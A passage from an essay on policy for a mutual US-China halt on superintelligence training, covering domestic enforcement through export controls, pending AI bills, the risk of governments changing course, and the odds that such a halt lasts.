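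A sincere American promise not to use a superintelligence against China might reduce the risk of war over military dominance. But if China's leaders feared extinction because they thought American developers would lose control of the superintelligence, the promise would not make them any safer, and they would still want the training to stop.

### What a government can enforce at home

A government that consents to a limit has to impose it on its own companies, which is much easier than imposing it on another great power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing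 System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

No foreign state had to threaten anyone, and there was no risk of war. This is the kind of enforcement Acheson thought possible in 1946, in which a state acts against people under its own authority. Beijing has similar power over Chinese companies, as it showed when it held back Nvidia chips they wanted to buy.

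The episode is weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a cap on training. Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it internally or from training a better one. To enforce a cap, officials would need to know what was running in the data centres and have legal powers that did not depend on exports. Even these powers would not help if the forbidden project belonged to the government itself.

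Congress has not yet provided such powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an AI limit because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

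A law of this kind could make American consent more believable to Beijing, because it would be public and a president could not repeal it alone. But Congress could repeal it without China's agreement.

### When a government changes its mind

Patell and Guest call a change in a state's aims a "type shift". It can happen because new people take office or because those already in office change their goals. A rival may expect the latter as the state gets close to dominance. Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 and could drop the understandings of 2026 without notice, because none of them is a treaty.

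New evidence could have the same effect without any change of leader. Suppose both governments think they are 50 per cent likely to lose control of a superintelligence, and both halt. Then American researchers find a method that seems to cut the risk to 20 per cent. By the earlier formula, racing alone now has a payoff of 4.8, more than a mutual halt. Progress in AI safety could therefore weaken a halt that rested on fear, especially if one country kept the method to itself. A serious accident would strengthen such a halt.

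A halt may have to last for decades. If each government had a 2 per cent chance of abandoning the halt each year, the chance that both would keep to it for 30 years would be about 30 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 74 per cent. These figures assume that the risk stays constant and that the two governments decide independently, which is unlikely. Habit and trade might strengthen the halt over time, while cheaper training would make leaving more tempting. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew.

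States can use two measures to slow a government's change of mind and make it easier to see, though neither stops a government that has already decided. Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy, partly because each meeting gives new evidence of what the other side intends. A notice period, like the twelve months in MIRI's draft, would give the other government time to argue or make an offer.

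The argument for consent offers little at that point. In the payoff table, a state that sees its rival racing should race too, which leaves both with the outcome they had agreed to avoid. For this reason, the MIRI supplement does not rely on consent alone. It calls for monitoring and enforcement even if most governments understand the danger, and accepts that those governments may have to use military force against one that does not. If that one is the United States or China, they would be using force against a nuclear-armed state.
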